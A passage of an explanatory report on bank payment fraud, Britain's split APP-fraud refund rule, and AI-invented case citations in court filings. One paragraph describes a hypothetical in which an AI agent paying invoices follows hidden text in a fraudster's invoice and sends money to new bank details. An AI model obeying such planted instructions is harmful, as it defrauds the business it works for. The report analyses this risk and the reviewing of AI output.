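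The New York Fed guarded mainly against risks to itself. The Daily Star's *Before BB heist, Fed feared cyber attacks* reports that officials had discussed an attack through SWIFT for several years but concentrated their security resources on money laundering and sanctions. Paying somebody under sanctions would have been the Fed's own failure, whereas a theft from a customer's account was mainly the customer's loss. According to PYMNTS, its general counsel later wrote that the Fed had confirmed the orders through a reasonable security procedure. This was also a legal argument, because American law on bank transfers generally leaves such losses with the customer if the bank has followed an agreed and commercially reasonable procedure. The Fed risked its reputation and a lawsuit, but most of the loss fell on others.

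RCBC had even less financial reason to look closely. It allegedly collected $50,646 in fees on the four deposits, about six cents for every $100, and earned more when the thieves changed dollars into pesos. A receiving bank gains nothing by asking questions if it can keep the fees and leave the loss with the sender. This is one argument for making banks at both ends share the cost of fraud, as Britain now does for some payments. Pan Asia was in a similar position but behaved differently. It may have worried that if it let a customer spend the $20 million, it would later have to repay the money itself.

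### Lawsuits and repairs

Bangladesh Bank threatened to sue the New York Fed but sued RCBC and others instead. A federal court dismissed the first case, filed in 2019, because the bank had not made out a racketeering claim, according to *US court dismisses Bangladesh suit vs RCBC*. The bank then sued in a New York state court, which refused in January 2023 to dismiss the claims against RCBC. *RCBC mulls over appeal of NY decision on Bangladesh cyberheist* (2024) reports that an appeal court threw out three of the claims in February 2024. The court also found that New York had no jurisdiction over four of the individual defendants, but let the rest of the case proceed. The two sides were still arguing over confidential documents and witness interviews in April 2026, according to Supreme Court, New York County's *Bangladesh Bank v Rizal Commercial Banking Corp* (2026).

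In September 2025 a court in Dhaka ordered the seizure of $81 million from RCBC (*Reserve theft*, 2025), but the police said they did not yet have the money. The criminal investigation in Bangladesh has moved even more slowly. On 25 November 2026 the police missed their deadline to submit a report, for the hundredth time, according to the Bangladeshi news site bdnews24 (2026). Bangladesh has recovered about $15 million from a casino owner, and $66.4 million is still missing.

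The New York Fed set up a 24-hour emergency hotline for its account holders, which would have helped on that Saturday. It also said it had strengthened its payment security but gave no details. SWIFT helped rebuild Bangladesh Bank's connection to the network and began a security programme for its members, who must now attest each year that they meet mandatory controls. These controls make credentials harder to steal, but a paying bank still needs a way to recognise orders sent with stolen credentials.

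### If the payments had moved faster

The New York Fed's format check was already automatic, and it delayed the hackers by only a few hours. Faster rejections would have let them correct their orders sooner.

A better screening program might never have raised the sanctions alert. *Can LLMs Improve Sanctions Screening in the Financial System?* (Allen and Hatfield, 2025) reports that large language models produced 92% fewer false alarms and detected 11% more true matches than the best conventional name-matching method. The "Jupiter" alert was a false alarm, so a program of this kind would probably have cleared that order and every other order flagged for the same word. Up to $850 million more could then have left the account. A bank that judged the new program only by its sanctions results would not know that it had lost a check against theft.

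Automation could also have stopped the entire theft. A program that compared each order with the previous 285 could have held the first payment to an individual within seconds, along with the 33 or so that followed. It would not have depended on coincidence, and it would have caught the $81 million that the Fed's staff missed. For this to work, the Fed would have had to confirm the held orders through a channel the hackers did not control.

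Faster processing in Colombo would have helped the thieves. A program that compared the payee's name with the account name might have rejected "Fundation", but the hackers could have corrected the spelling and tried again, as they did with the missing routing banks. A more tolerant program would have accepted the misspelling. Pan Asia held the $20 million from 4 February until Bangladesh Bank asked for it back on the 9th. The foundation's head had already left instructions to move $18.84 million of it to two other accounts as soon as it cleared. If Pan Asia's system had released large deposits automatically, that money could have left the foundation's account before anybody in Dhaka had read the first query from New York.

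## Finance: Britain's rule that both banks pay for payment fraud

The Philippine bank that received most of the money stolen from Bangladesh Bank had little to lose by releasing it. British banks were in a similar position when criminals used accounts they held there to collect money from other banks' customers. Since October 2024, the bank that receives such a payment has usually had to pay half the victim's refund. The rule is a large test of whether a firm checks more carefully once it must share losses that used to fall on others.

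### Payments that the customer authorises

In authorised push payment fraud, or APP fraud, a criminal deceives a customer into sending money. Suppose a homeowner owes a builder £10,000. A criminal breaks into the builder's email and tells the homeowner that the firm's bank details have changed, so she pays the criminal instead. Her bank receives the order from her, on her own phone, so passwords and other checks against impostors don't help.

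The *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) from UK Finance, the banks' trade association, records 248,070 cases in 2025, with losses of £576.4 million. In 71% of cases the victim paid for goods or services that never arrived, losing £671 on average. Fake investments made up only 6% of cases but 38% of losses.

Banks now compare the name the customer types with the name on the receiving account, which makes frauds like the builder's harder. Payments diverted from a genuine payee accounted for over half of losses in 2020 but under a quarter in 2025. The check does little to stop fake investments, because the victim intends to pay the fraudster's account.

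Faster payments have also left less time to intervene. EMM Legal's *APP Fraud* explains that transfers between banks took three working days until 2008, when the Faster Payments network cut this to a few seconds. A criminal can now empty the receiving account before the victim has second thoughts. Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), which the regulator commissioned, found that sending banks recovered only 16% of the money in claims that qualified for a refund.

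### Why the receiving bank had little reason to look

The receiving bank often has the better chance of spotting the fraud. It holds the mule account, an account often in somebody else's name that a criminal uses to collect and move stolen money. The account may be new, receive large sums from strangers and send the money straight out again. The homeowner's bank may see only one plausible payment to a builder.

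But the victim was another bank's customer, and the receiving bank usually bore none of the loss. Stricter checks would have cost it money and turned away some honest customers. Before the rule, the firms that received the most fraud relative to their total payments had rates 25 to 40 times as high as those that received the least.

The consumer group Which? filed a formal complaint about APP fraud in September 2016, according to Freshfields (2024). Many large banks later joined a voluntary code on refunds. In 2023 its members reimbursed 68% of their customers' losses, while firms outside it reimbursed 17%, excluding TSB, which had its own refund guarantee. The code did little about incoming fraud, because members and non-members alike generally paid nothing when the money arrived in one of their accounts.

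### What the rule requires

The Payment Systems Regulator, which oversees Britain's payment networks, brought in compulsory refunds for payment fraud on 7 October 2024. They cover individuals, very small businesses and small charities that send money between British accounts through Faster Payments. The Bank of England applied similar terms to CHAPS, a network for large payments. The sending bank normally has to refund the victim within five business days, and the receiving bank pays half.

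The limit is £85,000 per claim, down from the £415,000 that the Payment Systems Regulator originally planned. The regulator's *Faster Payments APP scams reimbursement requirement* (2024) explains that the lower limit still covers almost all victims while reducing the financial risk to payment firms. TLT's *Reforms to APP fraud regulation* gives the regulator's estimate that the limit covers 99.8% of Faster Payments cases and 90% of their value.

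A bank can deduct up to £100 from each refund. It can also refuse a customer who took too little care, for example by ignoring a specific warning, but City AM's *UK launches world-first bank transfer fraud refund scheme* reports that the bank must prove "gross negligence". A bank can do neither if the customer's vulnerability made the scam materially harder to resist. Customers must normally claim within 13 months. The rule excludes payments abroad, payments to cryptocurrency exchanges, most transfers between a customer's own accounts, and ordinary disputes over faulty goods.

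The Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024 also gave banks more time to investigate. Since 30 October 2024, a sending bank has been able to delay a payment until the end of the fourth business day after it receives the order. Previously it had to deliver the money by the end of the next business day. The bank can use the extra time only if it has reasonable grounds to suspect that somebody has deceived the customer and needs the time to contact the customer or someone else, such as the police. In the builder's case, a bank employee could ask the homeowner to ring the firm on a number she already had.

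### One £10,000 fraud, before and after

Suppose that the criminal has spent the homeowner's £10,000 and that her bank does not deduct the optional £100.

| Arrangement | Homeowner loses | Sending bank loses | Receiving bank loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the rule, if her bank refused a refund | £10,000 | £0 | £0 |
| Before the rule, if her bank refunded her in full | £0 | £10,000 | £0 |
| Since October 2024 | £0 | £5,000 | £5,000 |

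Suppose the receiving bank could catch such frauds by reviewing new accounts that suddenly take in large sums, at a cost of £2,000 for each £10,000 fraud it stopped. Before the rule, the bank would have spent £2,000 and saved nothing. Under the rule, it saves £5,000, so it gains £3,000. The check would always have saved more than it cost, but the savings used to go entirely to the victim or the victim's bank.

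Stopping a £10,000 fraud now saves the sending bank £5,000. This is a gain for a bank that used to refuse refunds, since it previously saved nothing, but a bank that paid full refunds used to save the whole £10,000. If a bank that paid full refunds telephoned customers about suspicious payments at a cost of £6,000 per fraud stopped, the calls would now cost more than they save.

Frontier Economics says the rule reinforces the incentives of banks that were already giving refunds. This seems right for incoming payments but doubtful for outgoing ones. A large bank that sends and receives similar amounts in fraudulent payments may pay about as much in total as before, but it can now reduce that total by policing those of its accounts that receive them.

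### Equal shares or one payer

In Varian's total-effort model, the party that can prevent a failure most cheaply should bear its full cost to everyone. If the receiving bank can stop a £10,000 fraud for £2,000, bearing half the loss is enough to make it act. The equal split fails when the cheapest check costs between £5,000 and £10,000 per fraud stopped, because neither bank will pay for it even though it would prevent a larger loss. With two equal payers and a constant price for checking, twice the optimal amount of fraud gets through, but this is still much better than if neither bank bore any loss.

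Splitting the loss can also leave the bank with higher prevention costs to stop the fraud. Suppose the sending bank could stop it for £4,000 and the receiving bank for £2,000. Either bank would act if it expected the other not to, so the receiving bank might leave prevention to the sending bank.

To follow Varian's advice, though, the regulator would have to know which party could prevent each fraud most cheaply. The receiving bank is more likely to stop a fraud when a mule account collects money from many strangers. When a customer who normally makes small payments suddenly empties a savings account, the sending bank has the better chance, and it can speak to that customer before the money leaves. The two banks are likely to miss different frauds, so it is useful for both to check. Charging one bank for everything would remove the other's financial reason to do so. Varian also acknowledges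 that charging the party that can prevent fraud most cheaply is correct only in rather special circumstances.

The equal split is hard on a receiving bank that took every reasonable precaution, which pays the same half as one that opened an account on false papers. Varian's standard of due care would spare the careful bank, and it can produce the right effort in every case the model covers. But it would require somebody to judge each bank's conduct, which the fixed split avoids. According to the Payment Systems Regulator (2026), firms refunded £316 million on about 301,500 qualifying claims in the first 18 months, or roughly £1,050 per claim. A proper inquiry into a claim could easily cost more than that.

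### What receiving banks changed

Most of the 23 payment firms that gave Frontier Economics data had strengthened their checks on incoming money since 2023. They built systems to monitor accounts and profile customers, or bought tools to detect mule accounts. Some added specialist staff or began to delay suspicious incoming payments. Fewer took steps to stop criminals moving the money on to another account.

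One firm outside the old code said the cost of refunds led its chief executive to review its fraud controls. It began holding riskier payments, monitoring incoming money more closely and giving clearer warnings when names did not match. Its losses were about half what it had forecast. A member of the code said it would not have made major changes to its handling of mule accounts at that time without the rule. These reports come from the firms themselves, but they fit the incentives in the worked example.

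### Did the rule reduce fraud?

Frontier Economics compared scams that took place in the rule's first year with those from April to December 2023. The monthly value of scams was about 21% lower under the rule, a reduction equivalent to £73 million a year. The number of fraudulent payments fell from about 39,600 a month to 34,700. Reimbursement rose from 54% of losses to 65%. The Payment Systems Regulator gives a rate of 88% because it counts only claims that qualify under the rule.

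UK Finance's figures, which include businesses of all sizes and payments abroad, are less encouraging.

| Year | Losses | Cases | Share of losses returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | £421m | 154,614 | 42% |
| 2021 | £583m | 195,996 | 44% |
| 2022 | £485m | 207,372 | 59% |
| 2023 | £460m | 232,427 | 62% |
| 2024 | £484m | 231,474 | 56% |
| 2025 | £576m | 248,070 | 61% |

Much of the disagreement arises because Frontier Economics dates each scam by when the victim paid, while UK Finance dates it by when the bank closed the claim. Victims of fake investments may take 18 months on average to report them, so many of the scams in the 2025 claims probably began before the rule. Frontier also had to leave out scams that victims took more than six months to report, so its 21% figure is weak evidence about investment frauds that are reported late.

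Timing does not explain everything. Excluding investment scams, the losses reported by UK Finance did not fall: they were £352 million in 2023 and £355 million in 2025. Fraud against British consumers at home may still have fallen if a rise in payments abroad offset the improvement. But Business Quarter's *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m* (2026) reports that APP cases rose by 25% year on year in the first half of 2026, and losses by 22% to £316 million. About 69% of those cases were purchase scams, which victims tend to discover when the goods fail to arrive. The first-year fall may therefore be partly reversing, although the Payment Systems Regulator's count of qualifying claims was fairly steady up to March 2026.

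The improvement in refunds also looks smaller in UK Finance's data. Victims with personal accounts got back 68% of their losses in 2023 and 64% in 2025. Growth in frauds that the rule excludes could explain the difference. The gain is clearer at firms outside the old code, several of which raised their reimbursement rates by 17 to 27 percentage points.

### Separating the rule from earlier trends

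Losses fell 21% between 2021 and 2023, before the rule existed, according to UK Finance. Plenitude Consulting's *Final APP scam performance data released by PSR* reports a further 18% fall in the first half of 2024 compared with a year earlier, using different data. Banks preparing for the rule may have caused some of that later fall, since the regulator had published the final terms in December 2023. Frontier Economics treats January to September 2024 as a transition period and excludes it from its comparison.

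The rule applied to every firm on the same day, so there are no unaffected banks to compare. Frontier's best evidence is the difference between firms. The five with the highest rates of incoming fraud cut them by 52% to 94%, while the five with the lowest rates cut them by at most 23%, and some made no reduction. Firms picked out for an unusually bad period tend to improve afterwards anyway, which explains some of this pattern. But it is unlikely to explain such large cuts at all five firms, especially since firms also said they had spent money because of the rule. The rule probably caused a good part of the first-year fall, but its share can't be measured.

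It is also uncertain whether the rule's benefits have exceeded its costs. Frontier estimates that firms spent an extra £44–56 million a year on fraud prevention and administration. Subtracting this from the £73 million reduction in fraud leaves a net benefit of £17–29 million. Scams that victims had not yet reported might add £18 million. But if the rule caused the whole £39 million rise in consumer fraud sent abroad, the result, including that £18 million, would be between a £4 million loss and an £8 million gain. These figures exclude victims' distress and any growth in fraud that the rule prevented.

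### Careless customers and small firms

A customer who expects a refund has less reason to be careful. Varian raises a similar problem, that large compensation payments may even lead people to seek injury. In Varian's simplest case, compensation does no harm because the injured party should not be spending anything on prevention. Bank customers are different, since the homeowner could have stopped the fraud with one telephone call.

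There is little sign of carelessness so far. Firms rejected about 3% of claims because customers had taken too little care, and people falsely claiming to be victims accounted for only 0.5% of claims by value. However, banks told Frontier that the standard of care was hard to use even when they thought a customer had been careless, so the low rejection rate is weak evidence. Only 24% of consumers knew about the policy in January 2025, and carelessness could grow as more people learn they can get a refund.

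The £100 deduction gives customers some reason to be careful, but it can leave the victim of a small fraud with nothing. City AM reports that nearly a third of cases in the year before the rule involved less than £100.

Small and growing firms worry about the cost of refunds. For most firms Frontier examined, this cost fell or rose by less than 0.5% of revenue, but at one it rose by 2.6%. A&O Shearman's *UK PSR independent review of APP reimbursement policy finds reduction in payment fraud* (2026) reports no evidence of firms leaving the market. A bank with high refund costs may have been letting in a lot of fraud. In the first half of 2024, according to Plenitude Consulting, the smaller receiving firms had a fraud rate 41 times that of the 14 largest banking groups. A general exemption for small firms would give criminals an obvious place to open accounts.

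### Fraud that moves and payments that don't

Criminals can avoid the rule by asking victims to send money abroad. Consumer losses from such payments rose from £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025, after several fairly stable years. Losses on payments to cryptocurrency exchanges rose from roughly £59 million to £153 million over the same period. The crypto increase is weaker evidence that criminals are avoiding the rule, because it began well before the rule and the crypto market was growing. The Payment Systems Regulator accepts in *Payment fraud falls by £73m following PSR reimbursement scheme* that criminals are adapting.

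The rule could also lead banks to check too much. A bank bears half the cost of a fraud it misses, but delaying a genuine payment mostly inconveniences the customer and the payee, which is also an external cost. After the rule took effect, about £116 of every £1 million sent through Faster Payments was fraudulent. If a program held 1% of payments by value and caught every fraud, it would still delay about £85 of genuine payments for every £1 of fraud.

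Frontier found more interruptions, mainly for payments that banks considered risky, but no clear evidence that people were using Faster Payments less. It did not estimate the cost of the delays, which the regulator had earlier put at £6–25 million a year. The upper figure would offset most of the £17–29 million net benefit that Frontier estimated.

### Platforms, telephone companies and AI agents

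Banks complain that only they have to reimburse victims, although most scams begin elsewhere. According to Business Quarter, 58% of APP cases in the first half of 2026 began online and 16% through telecommunications networks, and each route accounted for 33% of losses. A platform can collect a fee for carrying a fraudulent advertisement without having to contribute to the victim's refund.

Varian's reasoning supports UK Finance on this point, although UK Finance has an obvious interest in sharing the cost with platforms. In one trial, sharing intelligence with a large platform increased detection of fraudulent advertisements by 30%. If removing an advertisement costs less than questioning everyone who responds to it, the platform should have a financial reason to remove it.

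Dividing refunds equally among three firms, however, would weaken the banks' incentives. Each would pay about £3,333 of the homeowner's £10,000, so a bank would no longer gain from a check that cost £4,000 per fraud stopped. Charging platforms a penalty while keeping the banks' existing shares would avoid this. The Payment Systems Regulator's *APP scams policy roadmap* (2026) schedules a December 2026 consultation on collecting annual data about the platforms that fraudsters use, with decisions in May 2027, but does not propose such a penalty.

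The present rule also assumes that the criminal deceives a person. *AI is Becoming a Fraud Intermediary. Are Payment Rules Ready?*, published in December 2026 by the London security think tank RUSI, describes a hypothetical small business that lets an AI agent pay invoices below £1,000. A fraudster sends an invoice with hidden text telling the agent to use new bank details, and the agent follows the instruction. The bank could argue that the business had authorised the agent to pay, so the protection for unauthorised payments would not apply. The refund rule might not apply either, because it covers a fraudster who deceives "a consumer", and it is unclear whether that includes deceiving the consumer's software. If neither protection applies, the business bears the whole loss and neither bank owes a refund, as before the rule. The business has also lost a check of its own, since an owner who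 paid the invoices personally might have noticed that a familiar supplier's account number had changed.

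## Court filings drafted with AI, and chains in which several organisations rely on it

Some lawyers have filed documents drafted by an AI system without looking up the cases it cited. The filing then goes to the opposing lawyers, to a judge and the judge's clerks, and sometimes to an appeal court. Any of them can look up a citation and point out that the case does not exist. Courts publish many of their decisions, and these often show how far an invented case got and who noticed it.

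### How a model invents a case

American lawyers cite a case by its name and its place in a published series. "Mata v. Avianca, 678 F.Supp.3d 443" means that the decision starts on page 443 of volume 678 of the Federal Supplement's third series. A language model writes by predicting what text is likely to come next, based on patterns in its training text. That text includes many citations, so the model can easily produce two plausible names, a volume and a page number in the right order. Unless the system also searches a legal database, it does not check whether the case exists.

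*When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* (2026) argues that citations invented by AI are a foreseeable engineering risk rather than a random glitch. If so, lawyers have little excuse for not guarding against them. In the early cases, many lawyers said they had not known AI could make things up, or had treated the chatbot like Westlaw, a subscription database of real decisions.

Some lawyers have filed AI-drafted documents without looking up each cited case and reading enough of it to confirm that it supported the argument. The best-known example is Mata v. Avianca, a 2023 injury claim against an airline. According to Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database of court decisions on such filings, the passenger's lawyers used ChatGPT and cited at least six cases that did not exist. When the airline's lawyers and the court questioned the cases, the passenger's lawyers submitted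 copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also written. The copies could not confirm that the cases were real because they came from the source of the original error. The judge fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000.

The risk that a filing contains a false citation depends on the model used and the number of citations. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, gave the same 92 drafting prompts to eight generations of ChatGPT models and looked up more than 8,000 citations. About 25% of the citations from early GPT-3.5 models were false. The rate was 1.23% for the best GPT-4o release, from mid-2024, but 6.57% for GPT-5.1, from late 2025. If errors are independent, a brief with 20 citations has a 22% chance of containing at least one false citation at the GPT-4o rate and a 74% chance at the GPT-5.1 rate.

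Tools made for lawyers search real documents before they answer, but they make mistakes too. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) cites an evaluation in which such tools gave false information on 17% to 33% of queries, although sellers had advertised some of them as free of hallucinations. (These are shares of queries, so they are not comparable with the citation rates above.)

### What the database counts

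Damien Charlotin, who teaches legal data analysis in Paris, began the database in April 2025. It held 129 cases about a month later, according to The Decoder's *Lawyers submitted AI-generated fake legal content*, and 2,334 by 23 November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026).

The number of new cases now seems to be falling. Charlotin recorded 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. The recent figures may rise as he finds more decisions. He attributes the decline mostly to better models. Liu and colleagues wrote in June that such filings were growing steadily, a fair reading of the figures at the time.

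People without a lawyer account for most of the American entries. In October 2026, Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, counted 885 entries for them and 587 involving lawyers. Those involving lawyers rose from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025 and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026. Stanford CIS examined an earlier sample of 114 cases, in which 90% of the law firms were solo practices or small firms. Small firms may have fewer people to check a draft, or larger firms may catch more of their errors before filing.

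The database has no column for who found the error. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* says that opposing lawyers often find the errors and judges sometimes do, but gives no proportions. The database also cannot show how many invented cases nobody noticed, because it covers only filings that a court discussed. Counts of pharmacists' interventions have the same weakness. Charlotin told Robert that there are not that many cases, all things considered. This reasonably describes the known cases, but the share that opponents and judges miss is unknown.

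### Invented cases in court orders

In Georgia, two invented cases got past a trial judge and into a court order. Nimat Shahid's husband filed for divorce in April 2022 and told her only by publishing a notice. The court granted the divorce in July. Shahid had moved to Texas, and in October 2023 she asked the court to reopen the case, saying her husband had not tried hard enough to find her.

The husband's lawyer, Diana Lynch, responded with a document citing seven cases, none of which appears to exist. The trial court refused to reopen the divorce, in an order that relied on two of the seven. In *Shahid v. Esaam* (Watkins, 2025), the appeal court noted that Lynch appears to have prepared the order herself, but it made no finding on how the cases got into the order. If she did prepare it, the judge was supposed to check a draft written by one side and apparently signed it without looking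 up the cases.

Shahid's side told the appeal court that the two cases were fictitious. Lynch ignored the point in the next brief and cited 15 more cases. Seven did not exist, and four were real but irrelevant. Lynch cited one of the invented cases to support a request for Shahid to pay the husband's legal fees.

The husband also argued that the appeal court could not review the ruling because it had no transcript of the hearing. That is the usual rule in Georgia, because appeal courts presume that trial courts follow the law. Here the invented cases overturned that presumption. If nobody had looked up the cases, the appeal court might well have trusted the trial court, which had apparently trusted Lynch.

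In June 2025, 20 months after Shahid's request, the appeal court cancelled the order and told the trial court to hold a new hearing. It ordered Lynch to pay Shahid $2,500, the most its rules allowed. At $300 an hour, that would buy about eight hours of a lawyer's time, probably less than the appeal took.

A California case about visits to a dog shows that an opposing lawyer can spread an error instead of catching it. Joan Pablo Torres Campos wanted shared custody of a dog that lived with his former partner. Her lawyer's letter refusing the request cited two invented cases. According to ABA Journal's *More courts are coming down on ‘non-offending counsel’ for AI missteps*, Torres Campos's lawyer replied without noticing and later drafted a proposed court order that cited them as real. The trial court adopted the order.

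Torres Campos appealed because of the invented cases. In March 2026 the appeal court agreed that the trial court had been wrong to rely on them, but said he had lost the right to complain because his own lawyer had submitted the order. The client bore the loss even though three professionals had handled the citations.

### Errors that began in judges' chambers

A court's decision goes back to the parties, so they can also catch the judge's errors. In July 2025, two federal judges withdrew orders after parties found errors in them.

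On 30 June Judge Julien Neals of New Jersey issued an opinion in a securities case against the drug company CorMedix. A law student working for him had used ChatGPT for research, against his rules. Defence lawyers listed the opinion's errors in a letter on 22 July, and Neals (2025) says he withdrew it once he had verified them. He wrote that withdrawing it avoided any irreparable harm, although the opinion had been on the record for about three weeks.

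On 20 July Judge Henry Wingate of Mississippi temporarily blocked a state law against diversity programmes in public schools. A clerk had used the AI search tool Perplexity to help draft the order. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Scrutinizes Federal Judges’ Apparent AI Use in Drafting Error-Ridden Rulings* says the order named parties who were not in the case, misquoted the state law and mentioned four people who did not appear in the case. The state's lawyers asked for a correction, and Wingate replaced the order on 23 July.

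Both judges normally put drafts through several reviews, including a check with citation software. Both say that somebody published an early draft before those reviews. As with Boeing's door plug, the usual checks were not done. The errors came from AI and were published because somebody released the wrong draft.

Wingate (2025) has since added a review by a second clerk, and his staff attach a printed copy of every cited case from Westlaw to the final draft. The printouts seem the better safeguard, because nobody can print a case from Westlaw if it does not exist. Neals put his ban on AI research and drafting in writing, but a ban would not have made much difference in his case, because the student was already breaking one. In *Judges' AI Blunders Spark Debate on Technology Use in Courts* (Bloomberg Government, 2025), other judges and law professors said that courts would gain more by embracing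 the technology.

The parties in these cases had good reasons to read closely and lawyers to do it. A person without a lawyer would have been much less likely to catch the same errors. Liu and colleagues point out that such people usually have no access to commercial databases and often do not know that AI can invent cases.

### Who pays for the checking

Suppose looking up a citation takes five minutes and a lawyer's time costs $300 an hour. Checking a brief with 20 citations then costs $500. If the drafter saves that money by skipping the check, the opponent and the court must each spend $500 to get the same assurance, for a total of $1,000.

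This probably understates the opponent's cost. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, explains that even with software that checks citations in bulk, a lawyer has to examine each apparent error, rule out a typing mistake, and write up the findings, all at the client's expense. Many citations support points that nobody disputes, so lawyers used to have little reason to look them up.

Courts can shift the cost back, but they do so unevenly.

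| Case | Who made the errors | Who noticed | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mata v. Avianca (2023) | Passenger's lawyers | Airline's lawyers and the court | $5,000 fine |
| Shahid v. Esaam (2025) | Husband's lawyer, then the trial court's order | Wife's side, on appeal | $2,500 to the wife |
| CorMedix (2025) | Judge's student assistant | Defence lawyers | Opinion withdrawn |
| Noland v. Land of the Free (2025) | Plaintiff's lawyer | Appeal court | $10,000 to the court, nothing to the opponent |
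| Torres Campos (2026) | Former partner's lawyer, then his own lawyer and the trial court | His side, on appeal | He lost the right to complain |
| Withers v. City of Aberdeen | Lawyers on both sides | Judge | Judge removed all the lawyers |

LawNext's *A New Wrinkle in AI Hallucination Cases* (2025) reports that in Noland, a California appeal court said it had spent excessive time trying to track down invented cases and then researching the issues itself. The court refused to award legal fees to the other side because that side's lawyers had not alerted it to the fakes. In Withers, both sides had filed invented cases, according to Clio's *AI Hallucinations in Court*, so they could hardly have checked each other.

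Judges increasingly expect lawyers to check the citations in their opponents' filings. The ABA Journal reports that a Minnesota court said it "should not be left as the last line of defense" against fictional cases. But EDRM's *Court Suggests That Opposing Counsel Also Failed to Check Citations* (2026) concludes that these decisions do not impose a formal duty to audit an opponent's citations.

Refusing to award fees gives opponents a reason to look for errors, but it also reduces what the drafter has to pay. A better approach is to reimburse an opponent who reports the errors. *Checking For AI Errors Is Now A Two Way Street* (Barago, 2026) describes an October 2025 ruling that did this. The court also let the offending side refile its motion without the invented cases, but did not let it replace them with new ones. In a Massachusetts insurance dispute, a federal judge ordered a lawyer to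 pay up to $10,000 of the opponents' costs, according to Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'*.

Fines alone are probably too small to make lawyers check. By Vaquill's count, 158 of the 587 American entries involving lawyers recorded a payment, with a median of $3,000. If a brief has a 22% chance of containing a false citation and the fine is $3,000, a $500 check pays for itself only if courts catch and fine at least 76% of offenders. If the chance of a false citation is 74%, courts need to catch and fine only 23%. Lawyers also risk their reputation, their client's case and sometimes their licence, which gives careful ones good reason to check anyway, though these risks also depend on somebody downstream finding the error.

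### When the later readers use AI too

An opposing firm or a court could save time by having AI read the filing, but this adds little protection if that AI makes the same mistakes as the one that drafted it.

Different models share many errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong answers. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% expected by chance. In a second dataset of 349 models, the figure was 42%, compared with 12.7% by chance. Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did more accurate models from different companies.

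Models bought from two different suppliers can still make the same errors. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them.

Suppose an AI system drafts filings that contain 100 wrong statements of law. The opposing firm's system checks each statement by answering the same legal question itself, and flags the statement if its answer differs. Suppose this second system gets 20% of questions wrong. If its errors were unrelated to the drafter's, it would get 20 of the 100 questions wrong and give the drafter's wrong answer on a third of those, so 6.7 errors would get through. If it gave the drafter's wrong answer on 60% of those 20 questions, which is the measured rate of agreement, 12 would get through.

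Even 12 is probably too low, because questions that are hard for one model are often hard for another, as with human checkers. If the checker got half of these 100 questions wrong, 30 errors would pass.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found even more overlap in errors. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, but the best single model was right on 90.5%. All 15 were wrong on 1.6% of questions. If they had failed independently, that figure would have been only about 0.003%, even if each model had got half the questions wrong.

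The overlap also appears outside multiple-choice tests. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), three models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google made forecasts on 568 questions. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, where 1 means they rise and fall exactly together. Earlier research on human forecasters typically found correlations of 0.1 to 0.3.

None of these studies tested invented citations, where the drafting and checking models should be less likely to make the same error. A second model is unlikely to invent the same case, and a search of a complete database will show that the case does not exist, whichever model runs the search. Like TAP's question to Safran, the search relies on records that the drafter cannot change. Shared errors are a greater danger when the cited case is real but does not support the claim, because the checker has to interpret the case and may misread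 it as the drafter did.

### How much human review an agent needs

A firm that uses AI can have people handle only the cases where the system is most likely to be wrong. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to work out how many cases people need to handle. The study tested 16 AI agent systems on 750 audits of patient records. For each audit, the agent had to answer a question, such as whether a patient had developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a scan, and give a confidence level. The firm accepts answers above some confidence level and sends the rest to a clinician.

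The method first finds the confidence level that meets a reliability target at the lowest cost, then checks that level on cases set aside for testing. The level passes only if the lower end of the statistical margin, not just the average, reaches the target.

Two of the systems were almost equally accurate without help, with GPT-5.4 right on 72.8% of cases and Sonnet 5 on 72.5%. Reaching a target of 76% took human review of 39.2% of cases with GPT-5.4, but only 29.6% with Sonnet 5. A hospital with 1,000 audits a month would therefore need 96 more human reviews a month if it chose GPT-5.4, even though that system was slightly more accurate without help.

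The result also depends on how good the reviewers are. If c is the share of answers that the firm accepts without review, a is the share of those that are right, and h is the share of reviewed cases that people get right, then overall reliability is

R = c × a + (1 − c) × h

Suppose the firm accepts 70% of answers, of which 80% are right, and sends the rest to reviewers. If reviewers get 90% of their cases right, overall reliability is 83%. If they get only 60% right, it falls to 74%, which misses the 76% target. To meet the target, reviewers must be right at least 67% of the time, before any allowance for statistical error.

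Chatrath and colleagues recommend reporting this break-even figure so that an auditor can compare it with the reviewers' performance. They also warn that reviewers' success may vary with the policy, because the cases an agent is least sure of may also be harder for people. A manager who measured reviewers on ordinary cases could therefore overestimate their success on these.

READY assesses one organisation at a time. A target of 76% still lets 24 wrong answers in 100 reach the next organisation. This may be acceptable if that organisation examines them, but dangerous if it relies on them. The next organisation could drop its review without changing the first one's READY result.

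### Reviewers with too much to read

Break-even figures also become unreliable when the amount of work grows. Suppose a clerk can properly examine 50 items a day and misses 20% of the errors in them. If 200 items arrive and the clerk has to approve them all, 150 go through unread, and the overall miss rate rises to 80%. Adding enough clerks would restore the original rate but use up some of the saving that justified the AI system.

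Courts may face this problem even if models become more accurate. Liu and colleagues found that newer models put more citations in each document and cited less famous cases, which take longer to check. If cheaper drafting also leads people to file more, courts could have more to check even as the error rate falls. For example, if the number of citations triples while the share that are false halves, judges have 50% more false citations to find.

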